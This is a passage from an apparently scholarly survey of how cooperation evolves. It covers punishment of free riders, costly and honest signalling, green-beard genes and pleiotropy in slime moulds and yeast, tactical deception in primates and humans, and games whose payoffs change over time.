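*Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* names two routes by which altruistic punishment might still evolve: competition between groups and the freedom not to take part. Competition between groups relies on a difference between the costs of contributing and punishing. Contributing everything costs 12 per round however many others contribute, but the cost of punishing depends on the number of free riders. If each punisher spends 1.33 on each free rider in the group, punishing costs an average of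 1 unit per round when a quarter of the population free rides and 0.04 when only 1% do.

When defectors are rare, punishers do only slightly worse than contributors who don't punish, so competition between groups has only a small disadvantage to offset. In 2003 Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson simulated groups that sometimes fought, with the more cooperative group more likely to win. Contributors who also punished defectors could persist in much larger groups than contributors who did not.

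This explains how punishment lasts better than how it starts. A lone contributor among three free riders ends the round with 8 units, but deterring all three would cost 12. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles addressed this problem in a 2010 model where people first find out how many others are willing to punish, and punish only if there are enough. Punishers then share the cost and can do well even while they are rare.

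Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, tested whether people behave as if punishment had evolved through group competition. They predicted that competition with another group would make people punish defectors more but would not change how much they punished cooperators. Both predictions held. However, the increase came entirely from people basing their punishment more closely on how much they expected others to punish. This is closer to the 2010 model, in which punishers coordinate, than to a model in which everybody punishes regardless of what others do.

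Evidence from different societies is also consistent with group competition but does not rule out other explanations. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* reports games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations. Populations that punished more also behaved more altruistically. Competition between groups could have spread punishment and altruism together, but a strong local norm of fairness would produce the same correlation however the norm arose.

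### The freedom to stay out

Christoph Hauert and colleagues proposed the second route in 2007. Suppose players can stay out of the public goods game and earn 24 by themselves, while each unit in the fund still grows to 1.6 units. If everybody in the game free rides, they get 20 each, so most people leave. A few contributors who find each other can then earn 32 each, and contributing spreads. Free riders then exploit the contributors, and the cycle starts again.

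Sometimes the people who restart the game are contributors who also punish. Free riders can't exploit them, so the cycle stops until cooperators who don't punish become common by chance. In the simulations, populations spent most of their time in this state. If everyone had to play, populations got stuck with everybody free riding, because punishment could not spread from a single punisher.

The result depends on Hauert's model allowing only contributors to punish. Rand and Nowak showed in 2011 that punishment no longer increases cooperation if free riders and those who stay out can also punish. Hauert's result also depends on people being able to leave the activity at any time without losing much, which fits a joint hunt better than the defence of a village.

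### Paying somebody to punish

A group can also hand punishment over to an official and charge everyone for it. If each of the four players pays 2 units per round for this, they end up with 30 each even when nobody free rides, compared with 32 if they could rely on each other. But the official can immediately see who hasn't paid the fee and fine them too, whereas with individual punishers, nobody can tell who would have punished a free rider if all players contribute.

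In the meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues, penalties imposed from outside raised cooperation about as much as penalties that players imposed on each other. This supports central sanctions as a way to sustain cooperation, although in most of these experiments the experimenter set up the system. Outside the lab, people would have to create it themselves, and everyone would prefer that others do the work.

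Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that paying people to punish can reduce cooperation. In their basic game, one player received $20 and either kept it all or split it equally with a second player. A third player could then take away $5 or $10 from the first. Among 950 participants, people shared about as often when facing an unpaid punisher as when there was no punisher. They shared less when they knew the punisher would get a bonus for punishing.

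In a 12-round version, paid punishers penalised 72% of those who kept everything, compared with 51% for unpaid punishers. They also penalised 23% of those who had shared, compared with 8%. With a $10 penalty, keeping the money therefore earned an average of about $12.80 and sharing $7.70 when the punisher was paid, compared with about $14.90 and $9.20 when the punisher was unpaid. The advantage of keeping the money was slightly smaller with paid punishers, yet people shared less. Sharing fell in the first round with paid punishers, before anyone had experienced a penalty from one.

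Alam and Rai conclude that punishment works partly because people learn from it what others think is right, and that paying punishers a bonus makes this less clear. They then programmed the game to always penalise those who kept everything and never those who shared. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but the gap between paid and unpaid punishers did not close. The gap disappeared when the rules allowed punishers to penalise only those who had kept everything.

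A $10 penalty at best makes keeping and sharing equally profitable, so none of these games gave people a financial reason to share. In the four-player game, five units of punishment make free riding a loss, and a paid official who reliably imposed that penalty might well succeed. The experiments are therefore evidence against weak or unpredictable punishment by people who profit from it, and weaker evidence against police or courts with clear rules. Participants didn't foresee the problem with paid punishers. When 399 people playing second player could choose whether to have a punisher, 42.5% chose a paid one, and choosing paid punishers who could impose severe penalties cost receivers about 20% of their earnings.

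### A reputation for punishing

Punishers may get their money back from people who watch them. According to the 2019 review *Punishment*, observers may cooperate more with someone they have seen punish a defector, either because they trust that person or because they don't want to be punished next. If a quarter of the money spent on punishment came back this way, a punisher in the four-player game would lose 3 units instead of 4. If all of it came back, the second-order problem would disappear.

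Reputation can't directly explain the Zurich results, because nobody there could see who had punished. The usual reply is that people evolved in small groups where others nearly always found out, and that they still react this way in the laboratory. Delton and colleagues made the same argument about helping strangers, and it has the same weakness, because it is hard to know how often our ancestors acted unseen. Alam and Rai's results fit the idea that people infer motives from punishment. On that view, a bonus should damage a punisher's reputation, since observers can suppose the punisher acted for the money.

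### Punishing cooperators

Everything so far assumes that punishers aim at free riders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter played the same ten-round game with about 1,100 people in 16 groups of participants around the world, and published the results in 2008. In some places people punished only low contributors. In others they punished high contributors just as much, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Balliet and colleagues calculated the effect of punishment on contributions in each place, in standard deviations:

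| Effect on contributions | Where |
|---|---|
| More than 1 | Australia, Britain, China, Denmark, Germany, South Korea, Switzerland (two cities), United States |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Belarus, Russia, Turkey |
| −0.2 to 0.1 | Greece, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine |

Deterrence depends on how much more free riders lose than contributors. If free riders lose 15 units and contributors lose 6, free riders are still better off, because the difference of 9 is less than the 12 they gain by free riding. Punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, including contributing nothing, if enough people penalise everything else. It can therefore enforce norms, but it does not explain why those norms favour cooperation.

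Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law. A correlation across 16 groups of participants can't establish which came first, or whether both have some other cause.

People may punish a contributor for several reasons. Participants in Zurich mentioned mistakes, a wish to earn more than others, and revenge on whoever they guessed had punished them. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* argues that no group can make sure its members punish only on its behalf, since a norm against having too much also gives rivals an excuse to attack anyone who is doing well.

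Revenge is a problem even where people punish the right targets. When players in another experiment by Nikiforakis could punish back, the effect of punishment on contributions fell from 1.63 to 0.51 standard deviations in fixed groups and from 1.03 to 0.21 in reshuffled groups. Many laboratory games rule out retaliation, so they probably understate the risk of punishing someone in a village where everyone knows who the punisher is.

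### Punishment outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that there is little evidence of individuals sustaining cooperation in real life by punishing free riders at their own expense. He accepted that the experiments reveal something about motives, but not that small societies rely on such individuals. Descriptions of these societies mostly show people gossiping, mocking or avoiding the offender, or acting together.

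If three contributors in the public goods game exclude the free rider and divide the fund among themselves, their 60 units grow to 96 and each gets 32 instead of 24. The free rider drops from 44 to 20, the same loss that eight units of punishment would cause. Because the contributors gain from exclusion, nobody has to be altruistic, and there is no second-order problem. Fehr and Gächter's own real-life example of punishment is of this type. During the British miners' strike of 1984, strikers expelled strike-breakers from football teams, made them sing alone in chapel, and boycotted shops that served them.

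Exclusion doesn't work for every public good. For example, a village can't easily stop one household from benefiting from its defence. Excluding free riders can also harm a group that needs them for something else.

Fehr and Gintis, among others, replied that effective punishment should be rare because the threat is enough. In Zurich, too, groups punished less once contributions had risen. Guala fairly objected that both the presence and the absence of punishment would then count as evidence for the theory. The reply helps only if the theory also predicts what would change without the threat. In the laboratory, removing the option to punish makes contributions collapse, but nobody can run that test on a whole society.

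Field studies describe further cases. Among the Turkana, Kenyan herders who raid their neighbours for cattle, men beat a warrior of their own age group if he deserts or acts like a coward, whether or not he endangered them. Among the Walbiri of Australia, the community decides whether someone has committed an offence such as theft or adultery, then appoints one person to carry out the punishment and others to protect that person. Among the Aranda, also in Australia, the offender's family might kill the punisher in revenge.

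These cases are good evidence that people outside the laboratory enforce norms on behalf of others. But in the Turkana and Walbiri cases, the group first decides on the punishment, then shares the risk or protects the punisher. This is closer to the 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles than to the Zurich experiments, in which anonymous students paid to punish others. Guala also questioned whether the punishers in such cases lose anything, and asked for an analysis of their costs and benefits. A Turkana man who takes part in a beating may gain the respect of his age group, and one who refuses may lose it. If so, the punishment is cooperative but not altruistic.

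## Limits on deception and cheating

A punisher acts after a defector has taken advantage of somebody. If cooperators could recognise defectors beforehand, they could refuse to help them, even in a one-shot game between strangers who know nothing of each other's past. Feigel proposed physical constraints on deception for this case.

### How recognition changes a one-shot game

Suppose players show some sign of what they are about to do, such as a facial expression or, in microbes, a protein on the cell surface. Cooperators help only partners who look like cooperators. They help another cooperator with probability s, and a defector fools them with probability f. If a share x of the population cooperates, the average payoffs are

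- s(b − c)x − fc(1 − x) for a cooperator
- fbx for a defector.

Cooperators earn more than defectors, and so spread, if

x > fc / [(s − f)(b − c)].

With b = 3, c = 1 and s = 0.9, the share of cooperators needed depends on f as follows:

| Chance that a defector fools a cooperator (f) | Cooperators spread if they exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
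| 0.6 or more | Never spread |

In a population of cooperators, each earns 1.8 and a rare defector earns 3f, so cooperation fails once f reaches 0.6. In general, cooperation can be stable only if b/c > s/(s − f). If cooperators always recognise each other (s = 1), the chance of spotting a defector, 1 − f, must exceed c/b, which is one third here. The same threshold applies to the chance of meeting again when cooperation depends on repeated encounters, and to the chance of knowing a partner's record when it depends on reputation.

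But f is unlikely to stay low. A defector that looks slightly more like a cooperator gets more help, so natural selection favors better disguises until cooperation collapses, unless something prevents defectors from copying the sign.

### Signals that cost something

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed an answer in 1975, while trying to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail. A peahen can't see directly how healthy a male is, but a male that survives with a burdensome tail must be in good shape. Zahavi called such ornaments handicaps. In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) recount how he later extended the idea to all animal communication, and even to human language and art, arguing that signals must be wasteful to be reliable.

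In 1977 Zahavi added a different idea, that males adjust their displays to their condition because the same display is a greater burden for a weak male than for a strong one. In Alan Grafen's 1990 mathematical model of this idea, better males display more at equilibrium, so females can judge males correctly by their displays. The economist Michael Spence had already made nearly the same argument about job applicants. A degree can identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing, as long as able people find it easier to get one.

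Grafen concluded that the model vindicated Zahavi, and that only costs enforce honesty. The Prisoner's Dilemma can test this. Suppose everyone cooperates and signals, and cooperators help only those who signal. A defector that doesn't signal gets nothing, and one that copies the signal gets 3 minus the cost of the signal.

| Cost of signalling to a cooperator | Cost of signalling to a defector | Cooperator earns | Defector that copies the signal earns | Is cooperation stable? |
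|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| −0.5 (a gain) | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | Yes |

A signal that lowers everyone's payoff by 1.5 leaves cooperators worse off without keeping defectors out. Cooperation is stable if the signal's effect on a defector's payoff is worse than its effect on a cooperator's by more than c = 1. The signal can leave a cooperator's payoff unchanged or even raise it.

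### Trade-offs instead of waste

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved a general version of this. Take a chick that begs its parent for food. The chick gains B(z) from an amount z, and would like more than ẑ, the amount that is best for the parent to give. Begging also affects the chick's fitness in other ways, for instance by using energy. Call this effect T, and count a loss as negative. Near ẑ, honest begging is stable if T has the form

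T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …, with ε > 0.

The second term cancels the chick's gain from asking for slightly more. If one more gram of food would be worth 0.5 to the chick, asking for that gram must also cause it a loss of 0.5. The third term ensures that the chick does worse on either side of ẑ. D is the chick's overall gain or loss from honest begging, and its value doesn't affect stability. If benefits and costs multiply instead of adding up, these terms are no longer independent, but honest signals can still be free or beneficial.

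Számadó and colleagues trace Grafen's contrary conclusion to his extra assumptions that stronger signals always cost more and that the worst signallers give no signal and incur no cost. Together these assumptions rule out cost-free signals from the start.

The disagreement is less about mathematics than about wording, since Grafen's model also requires signalling to reduce fitness less in better males. Penn and Számadó, who worked on both critiques, object mainly to the conclusion that animals are honest because they waste something. Measurements seem to support them. Begging harms chicks far less than biologists often assumed, and peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones. But finding that honest signals do little harm doesn't show that faking them would do a lot. To show that, a researcher would have to make a poor-quality animal produce a high-quality signal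 and measure the effect on the animal.

### Signals that an animal cannot fake

Some signals, which biologists call indices, may be honest because animals are physically unable to fake them. The calls of toads and red deer stags reliably indicate body size, which researchers attribute to anatomy. A small toad can't produce the croak of a big one, so f is close to zero without any penalty for lying. It can be hard to tell an index from a signal that animals could fake but would lose too much by faking. Some biologists have argued that this is why weak stags don't roar like strong ones. Penn and Számadó therefore recommend calling a signal an index only after somebody has demonstrated the constraint.

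Rivals can also deter each other from lying. Magnus Enquist modelled contests between weak and strong animals in which any animal can claim to be strong and the claim itself carries no penalty. Suppose the payoffs are those of the Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 6. Two weak animals settle a contest peacefully, weak animals give way to strong ones, and strong animals fight anyone else who claims to be strong. A weak animal that lies gains 1 against another weak animal, because it takes the whole prize instead of half on average, but loses 6 through injury against a strong one. Lying therefore does worse than honesty on average if more than one in seven opponents is strong.

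This helps to explain why many fights end before anyone is hurt. It explains less about the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a toad's croak indicates its size but not whether it will help a neighbour. A strong animal may be a defector, and it could produce a demanding signal as easily as a strong cooperator could. The table above applies only if the signal is harder for defectors to produce than for cooperators. The most direct way to ensure this would be for the same gene to produce both the signal and the help.

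### Green beards

Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its bearer a visible label, the ability to recognise the label in others, and a tendency to help those who have it. Richard Dawkins named it the green-beard gene, after his example of such a label. Carriers help only each other, so f is zero and helping can spread even when carriers are a very small share of the population. This works among non-relatives because the recipient always shares the gene for helping. Gardner and West, in *Greenbeards*, distinguish four types, some of which harm individuals without the label instead of helping those with it. In red fire ants, for example, workers that carry a particular variant of the gene *Gp-9* kill queens that lack it.

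Green beards are vulnerable to falsebeards, mutants that keep the beard but don't help. In a population of helpers, a falsebeard earns 3 while the helpers earn 2, so green beards should be short-lived unless the label and the help are hard to separate. *A polychromatic ‘greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba* lists candidates from bacteria to vertebrates but finds little evidence that most of the helping green beards explain whom animals or cells help in nature.

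Some of the best evidence comes from the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*. Its cells live alone until they starve, then gather into a structure in which about 20% die to form a stalk and the rest become spores at the top. Each cell carries a label protein and a receptor that binds matching labels, and the genes for the two proteins sit next to each other. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky, 2024) reports that cells whose receptor was always active moved mainly into the stalk region, and that normal cells mixed with them produced 24% more spores than normal cells alone. Cells without the receptor avoided the stalk and reduced their partners' spores by 24%, but only if the partners' label matched their own.

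A cell that keeps the label and loses the receptor is thus a falsebeard, but not a very successful one. Alone, it formed hardly any spores. In an equal mixture with the always-active strain, it produced 1.4 million spores to the other strain's 3.1 million, so its share fell from a half to under a third. The evidence for altruism is also incomplete, because the always-active cells did not produce significantly fewer spores in the mixture than alone. The experiment therefore shows the falsebeard's gain more clearly than the always-active strain's loss.

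In fission yeast, acid makes cells produce a sticky surface protein, and the resulting clumps protect the cells inside. Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, found that producing the protein slows growth without acid. They mixed equal numbers of non-producers and cells engineered to make the protein. After 36 hours, producers made up more than 80% of the clumped cells and less than 20% of the free-floating ones. Non-producers that got into the clumps harmed the producers, but when non-producers started at about 1% of the mixture, they became even rarer under acid stress. When Wu and Han used the ordinary laboratory strain instead of the engineered one, the clumps were less exclusive and contained many non-producers.

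### When cheating damages the cheater

A mutant may also be unable to stop helping without losing something else it needs, because one gene can affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. *Pleiotropy as a mechanism to stabilize cooperation* (Foster, Shaulsky and colleagues, 2004) reports a case in the same slime mould. Cells need the gene *dimA* to respond to the chemical that triggers them to become stalk. A cell without the gene doesn't respond, so it should avoid dying in the stalk. But when such cells develop together with normal ones, they are also kept out of the spores, and lose more than they gain by avoiding the stalk.

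Suppose a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma saves c but loses d because the mutation that makes it defect also damages something else. If individuals meet at random and a fraction x of them cooperate, a cooperator averages bx − c and a defector bx − d, so cooperation spreads if d is greater than c. With c = 1 and d = 1.5, cooperators do better by 0.5 at every frequency. This is by-product mutualism, and the cooperator is not an altruist, at least compared with the only alternative its genes allow.

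dos Santos, Ghoul and West (2018), in *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture*, questioned whether that really is the only alternative. They simulated cells in which a cooperative trait could be linked to a private trait that the cell needs to reproduce. If mutations could not break the link, cooperation always won against non-cooperators. If they could, cells first separated the two traits and then lost only the cooperative one. Cooperation then survived only where Hamilton's rule was satisfied, just as it did without any link. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* has done something similar in the laboratory, where mutants rewired their controls to stop producing a shared substance while keeping a private function. dos Santos and colleagues also point out that a permanent link would preserve any trait, including one that harms everybody.

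In a reply, *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups*, Bentley, Yates, Foster and colleagues (2022) argued that these simulated groups did not last long enough, since even a group that grows from a single cell eventually produces cheats by mutation. In their own simulated groups of up to 200 cells, cheats made up a quarter of the group after about 25 days without a link. Reaching that share took 40 days if half of the relevant mutations knocked out both traits, and did not happen within 50 days if all of them did. Groups with the link stayed productive for longer and replaced the others, even though mutations could break the link. Bentley and colleagues see a parallel in animals, where cells that begin to multiply abnormally often trigger their own death, which limits cancer.

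The two models conflict less than their titles suggest. Most of the groups simulated by Bentley and colleagues start from one cell, so relatedness is already high and the link protects cooperation that kin selection favours. Neither model gives much reason to think that such a link could start and maintain cooperation between unrelated individuals. Evidence from the slime mould supports this. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* reports that populations that evolved under low relatedness lost their fruiting bodies, the stalk and spore structures, so whatever *dimA* does to discourage cheating was not enough to preserve them.

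### Selection for better deception

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, argue that cooperation favours defectors who are better at deceiving. Defectors have no need to deceive someone who helps everybody, but they can gain by deceiving someone who helps only cooperators. The model includes conditional cooperators, plain defectors and deceivers. Conditional cooperators always recognise each other, but they mistake a plain defector for a cooperator with probability f. Deceivers also defect, but they try to hide it at a cost d and succeed with probability q. A deceiver therefore gets help from a conditional cooperator with probability f + q(1 − f).

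Suppose receiving help is worth b = 3, giving it costs c = 1, a plain defector gets help with probability f = 0.2, and hiding one's defection costs d = 0.3. In a population of conditional cooperators, each cooperator earns 2 and a plain defector earns only 0.6. If hiding works 80% of the time, a deceiver gets help in 84% of its meetings and earns 2.22, so deceivers take over. With no cooperators left to deceive, each deceiver then earns −0.3, and plain defectors replace them because they avoid the cost of hiding. Cooperation collapses even though plain defectors could not have invaded on their own. If hiding works only half the time, a deceiver earns 1.5 and cooperation survives. Deceivers and cooperators earn the same when hiding works about 71% of the time.

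Deceivers appear only briefly in this version of the model. In another version, cooperators become better at spotting deceivers as deceivers become more common, so q equals one minus the deceivers' share. With the same numbers, the population settles at 60% cooperators and 40% deceivers. The average payoff is then 0.94, less than half of what each player would earn without deceivers.

McNally and Jackson predicted from this that species that cooperate in more ways should also deceive more. They tested the prediction on 24 primate species, using published reports of deception, mostly from a survey of researchers who had watched the animals. Each species got a score from 0 to 3 for whether it forms coalitions, shares food and helps to raise others' young. Species with higher scores had more reports of deception, after allowing for shared ancestry, brain structure and how often scientists had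 studied the species. The estimated effect was about three times its standard error, both for free-ranging animals alone and with captive ones included.

McNally and Jackson call this initial support for their hypothesis, not an authoritative test. Almost all the reports are anecdotes, and the cooperation score is the same for a species that shares food daily and one that rarely does. The analysis also left out group size. Animals in large groups may have more occasions both to form coalitions and to mislead each other, which could produce the same correlation even if neither caused the other.

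Better detection does not always help cooperators, either. *Costly hide and seek pays* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) models cooperators, plain defectors and deceivers on a grid, where deceivers bear a cost to fool cooperators every time. The three types can then form a cycle in which cooperators displace plain defectors, plain defectors displace deceivers because they don't bear the cost of hiding, and deceivers displace cooperators. In some cases, when cooperators got better at spotting plain defectors, deceivers became more common and the cooperators' share hardly changed. Raising the cost of hiding could even make deceivers more common for a while, because it helped to eliminate their main rivals, the plain defectors.

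### Can people spot a defector?

The economist Robert Frank, who argued that emotions make threats credible, applied the same idea to cooperation. If feelings such as sympathy and guilt show in people's faces and are hard to fake, cooperators could find each other. In 1993 Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had strangers talk in groups of three for half an hour, then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two. The players also predicted each other's choices. Overall, 74% cooperated. Predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time and predictions of defection 43% of the time, compared with 74% and 26% for random guesses.

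These figures imply that players expected cooperation from about 89% of the cooperators and 60% of the defectors. With s = 0.89 and f = 0.6, cooperation can be stable only if help is worth slightly more than three times its cost, so b = 3 is just too low. With b = 5, cooperators would need to make up about half the population. People in this experiment predicted who would defect better than chance, but barely well enough for recognition to sustain cooperation on its own.

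People's ability to predict each other's choices also seems to depend on whether they know that a game is coming. In 2013 Joseph Manson, Matthew Gervais and Michelle Kline let groups of three students chat without telling them about the game that would follow, and the students predicted each other's choices no better than chance. In 2016 Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay combined all the known replications of the original design, in which players do know, and confirmed that people predict better than chance. Players who expect a game can ask each other what they intend to do, so part of their success may come from agreements that most people keep rather than from reading faces.

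People are poor at detecting outright lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of lie-detection experiments found that people correctly identified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. If cooperators relied on this ability alone, help would have to be worth nearly eight times its cost. People may miss lies because they assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) builds on this idea, known as truth-default theory. In its simulations of groups that share knowledge, cooperation recovered when institutions investigated and penalised deceivers as well as open defectors. Robert Trivers suggested another reason why lies are hard to detect. Deliberate lying is mentally demanding and can make people visibly nervous, so natural selection may have favoured people who believe their own false claims.

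Recognition therefore succeeds most clearly where a body can't hide the relevant trait, as in contests of strength or between cells that stick together. It can explain some of the cooperation between people who meet face to face, but it can't directly explain why many people help in anonymous experiments. Players who learn nothing about their partners are as likely to help a defector as a cooperator, so s equals f and cooperation can't spread, whatever the share of cooperators.

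## Games whose payoffs change over time

In the explanations so far, the payoffs stay fixed while the population changes. In nature, a dry or crowded year can change how much helping harms the helper and benefits the recipient, so the same act may be part of a Prisoner's Dilemma one year and a different game the next. Feigel argued that animals became social by passing through a series of games, so no single game has to account for cooperation.

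### Help that is costly only in some years

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with random meeting, the odds of cooperators to defectors shrink by a factor of e^c per unit of time. If the cost c varies from year to year, only its total matters. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 in two years out of three, but raises it by 3 in the third, a harsh year when the helper needs the neighbour it helps. The costs then add up to −1 every three years, and cooperators rise from 1% to 99% of the population in about 28 years. A biologist who measured payoffs only in ordinary years would call the helpers altruists and couldn't explain why they were spreading. If the harsh year raised the payoff by only 1.5, cooperators would die out.

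Changes in the benefit b make no difference, because b dropped out of the equation. When individuals meet once and at random, changing payoffs therefore allow this kind of help to evolve only if it benefits the helper on average over the years.

### Feigel's model

In Feigel's model, individuals compete for prizes too small to divide, such as a scrap of food or a chance to mate, and respond to each other either selfishly or cooperatively. Three inherited numbers describe an individual:

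- α, its chance of cooperating with a selfish opponent
- β, its chance of cooperating with a cooperative opponent
- ε, its sociability, which is the chance that it acts as a member of an alliance instead of alone.

In Feigel's model, individuals who act alone can tell what their opponent is about to do, from memory or some other clue. Feigel left the evolution of deception for later work. An individual in an alliance ignores its opponent, cooperates at random at its average rate, and gets no payoff. Feigel based the random behaviour on research on poor group decision-making, and the lack of payoff on the idea that allies dilute both the prize and the harm from losing.

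In the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating loses 1 against either kind of opponent, so α falls to zero and everyone becomes selfish. After that, nobody meets a cooperator, so β, the willingness to return cooperation, no longer affects anyone's payoff and can stay well above zero. While α is still falling, this willingness has visible effects. For example, if β is 0.8 and α is 0.05, individuals who respond to each other cooperate 20% of the time.

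In the Hawk-Dove game, the best response is the opposite of the opponent's move, so evolution pushes α towards 1 and β towards 0. With full sociability (ε = 1), the result is stable in every Hawk-Dove game. Each encounter pairs one cooperator with one exploiter, and individuals swap between the two roles. With V = 2, the average payoff is 1, the same as in a population of doves.

Sociability gives no advantage in any game. In Feigel's fitness formula, an individual's payoff depends on its opponents' sociability, not its own, so two groups that differ only in ε do equally well. Sociability can grow only while α and β are changing. When payoffs are fixed, α and β soon settle, before sociability has changed much. In Feigel's example of continued growth, the payoffs followed a 1,000-step cycle. On a scale where mutual cooperation earns 0 and mutual selfishness −1, the payoff for exploiting a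 cooperator varied between −1 and 3, and the payoff for being exploited between −2 and 2. A population's sociability therefore depends on its whole history of payoffs. Feigel offered this as a reason why otherwise similar groups differ so much in social abilities.

### How much depends on the alliances

These results depend heavily on how alliances affect an individual's payoff. Sociability is neutral because Feigel's payoff table gives the total an individual can earn over all its contests, so time spent in alliances does not reduce that total. If each contest had a fixed payoff instead, an individual that spent 90% of its contests in alliances would earn about a tenth as much as one that always acted alone, and sociability would disappear.

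The stable pairing of cooperator and exploiter also needs opponents that don't react. Suppose nobody acts in alliances, and everyone does the opposite of what their opponent does. *Essential conditions for evolution of communication within a species* (Feigel, 2008) showed that a slightly stubborn mutant, which sometimes stays selfish against a selfish opponent, then makes the others give way every time. With V = 2, the mutant gets 2 per contest, while the others average 1 among themselves. An ally who acts at random doesn't give way in response to stubbornness, so with full sociability the mutant only gets into more fights.

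In the 2008 version, ε became an individual's ability to make its opponent act at random. Feigel acknowledged there that the stable pairing breaks down if payoffs apply per contest instead of growing as contests become rarer. Communication developed only if the payoffs fluctuated around those of Hawk-Dove or two similar games, not if they stayed constant or fluctuated around those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

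The model therefore explains less about altruism than Feigel suggested in concluding that changing conditions produce sociability "based on contribution to the others at the personal expense". An animal that gives way in a Hawk-Dove game avoids a damaging fight. An ally gives up nothing overall, and in the stable state it acts selfishly half the time.

Feigel did not fit the model to data and compared it with observations only in general terms. For example, the remaining cooperation in a population that is turning selfish resembles the falling contributions in laboratory games. But those contributions fall within minutes, so learning is a more likely cause than natural selection. In 2008 Feigel added that humans, unlike other apes, went through extreme changes in population size. This fits the prediction that fluctuations speed up the evolution of communication, but it is a single case, and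 humans differ from other apes in many ways.

### Payoffs that evolve

In Feigel's model, outside factors change the payoffs. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let the payoffs evolve along with the strategies. They simulated populations of 100 players in endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, where each player's choice depended on the previous round. Mutations could change a player's strategy, or raise or lower both the benefit (B) it gets from a cooperating partner and its cost of cooperating (C). These started at B = 3 and C = 1 and were linked by B = 1.25C + 1.75.

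| Cost C | Benefit B | Gain from mutual cooperation (B − C) | B/C | Most forgiveness that keeps defectors out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| 2 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 2.1 | 53% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 20 | 26.75 | 6.75 | 1.3 | 25% |

Among cooperators, a mutant with a higher cost and benefit does better because B − C increases. But each step lowers B/C, which determines how forgiving a population can be. The last column uses the limit for generous tit-for-tat players, which is 1 − C/B in an endless game. Win-stay, lose-shift players can resist defectors only while B is more than twice C, and here that stops being true at a cost of about 2.3. In the simulations, defectors took over even as the potential gain from cooperation kept growing, and average payoffs often fell.

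Stewart and Plotkin then let a cooperator recover a share of the benefit when its partner defected. After cooperation collapsed, this share grew until the game became a snowdrift game, and most populations ended up with players who took turns cooperating and defecting.

The collapse depends on how costs and benefits are linked. When mutations raised only the benefit, cooperation remained stable. When costs rose faster than benefits, cooperation became more common, presumably because cooperators gained from mutations that lowered both. Population size may matter as well. Nowak found in 2026 that populations of 1,000 with frequent mutation kept cooperating until the cost reached 99.7% of the benefit, whereas the limit under Stewart and Plotkin's formula never exceeds 80%. If Nowak's result carries over to evolving payoffs, cooperation might never collapse in a larger and more varied population.

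### Resources that cooperation restores

Behaviour can also change the payoffs through the environment. Bacteria that release a useful enzyme enrich their surroundings, which makes it profitable to stop producing it. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, described the environment by a number n, from 0 when it is depleted to 1 when it is rich. In their main example the payoffs are:

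| Payoff to the row player | Rich: partner cooperates | Rich: partner defects | Depleted: partner cooperates | Depleted: partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when the environment is rich, but each player does best by cooperating when it is depleted. Let n be the state of the environment, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich). If a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn (1 + x)(1 − 2n) more than defectors, so they spread whenever n is below one half. Each cooperator restores the environment twice as fast as a defector degrades it, so the environment improves whenever more than a third of the population cooperates. When the environment is depleted, cooperators spread and it recovers. Defectors then take over, the environment declines, and the cycle repeats.

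With other payoffs, these swings can die down, or grow until the population spends longer and longer near the extremes. In one example where they die down, the population settles with a third cooperating and n at about 0.4. Whether cycles occur may also depend on how fast the environment responds. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, found that if a resource regrows or decays by itself, lasting cycles require the environment to change slowly enough compared with behaviour. In their model, simple harvesting of a shared stock, such as fish, never produced cycles.

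Weitz and colleagues found that if every state of the environment is a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators still die out and the environment ends up depleted. This can be avoided only if cooperating with a defector is better than defecting against one when the environment is poor, and even then it can still happen.

### When the same partners also meet again

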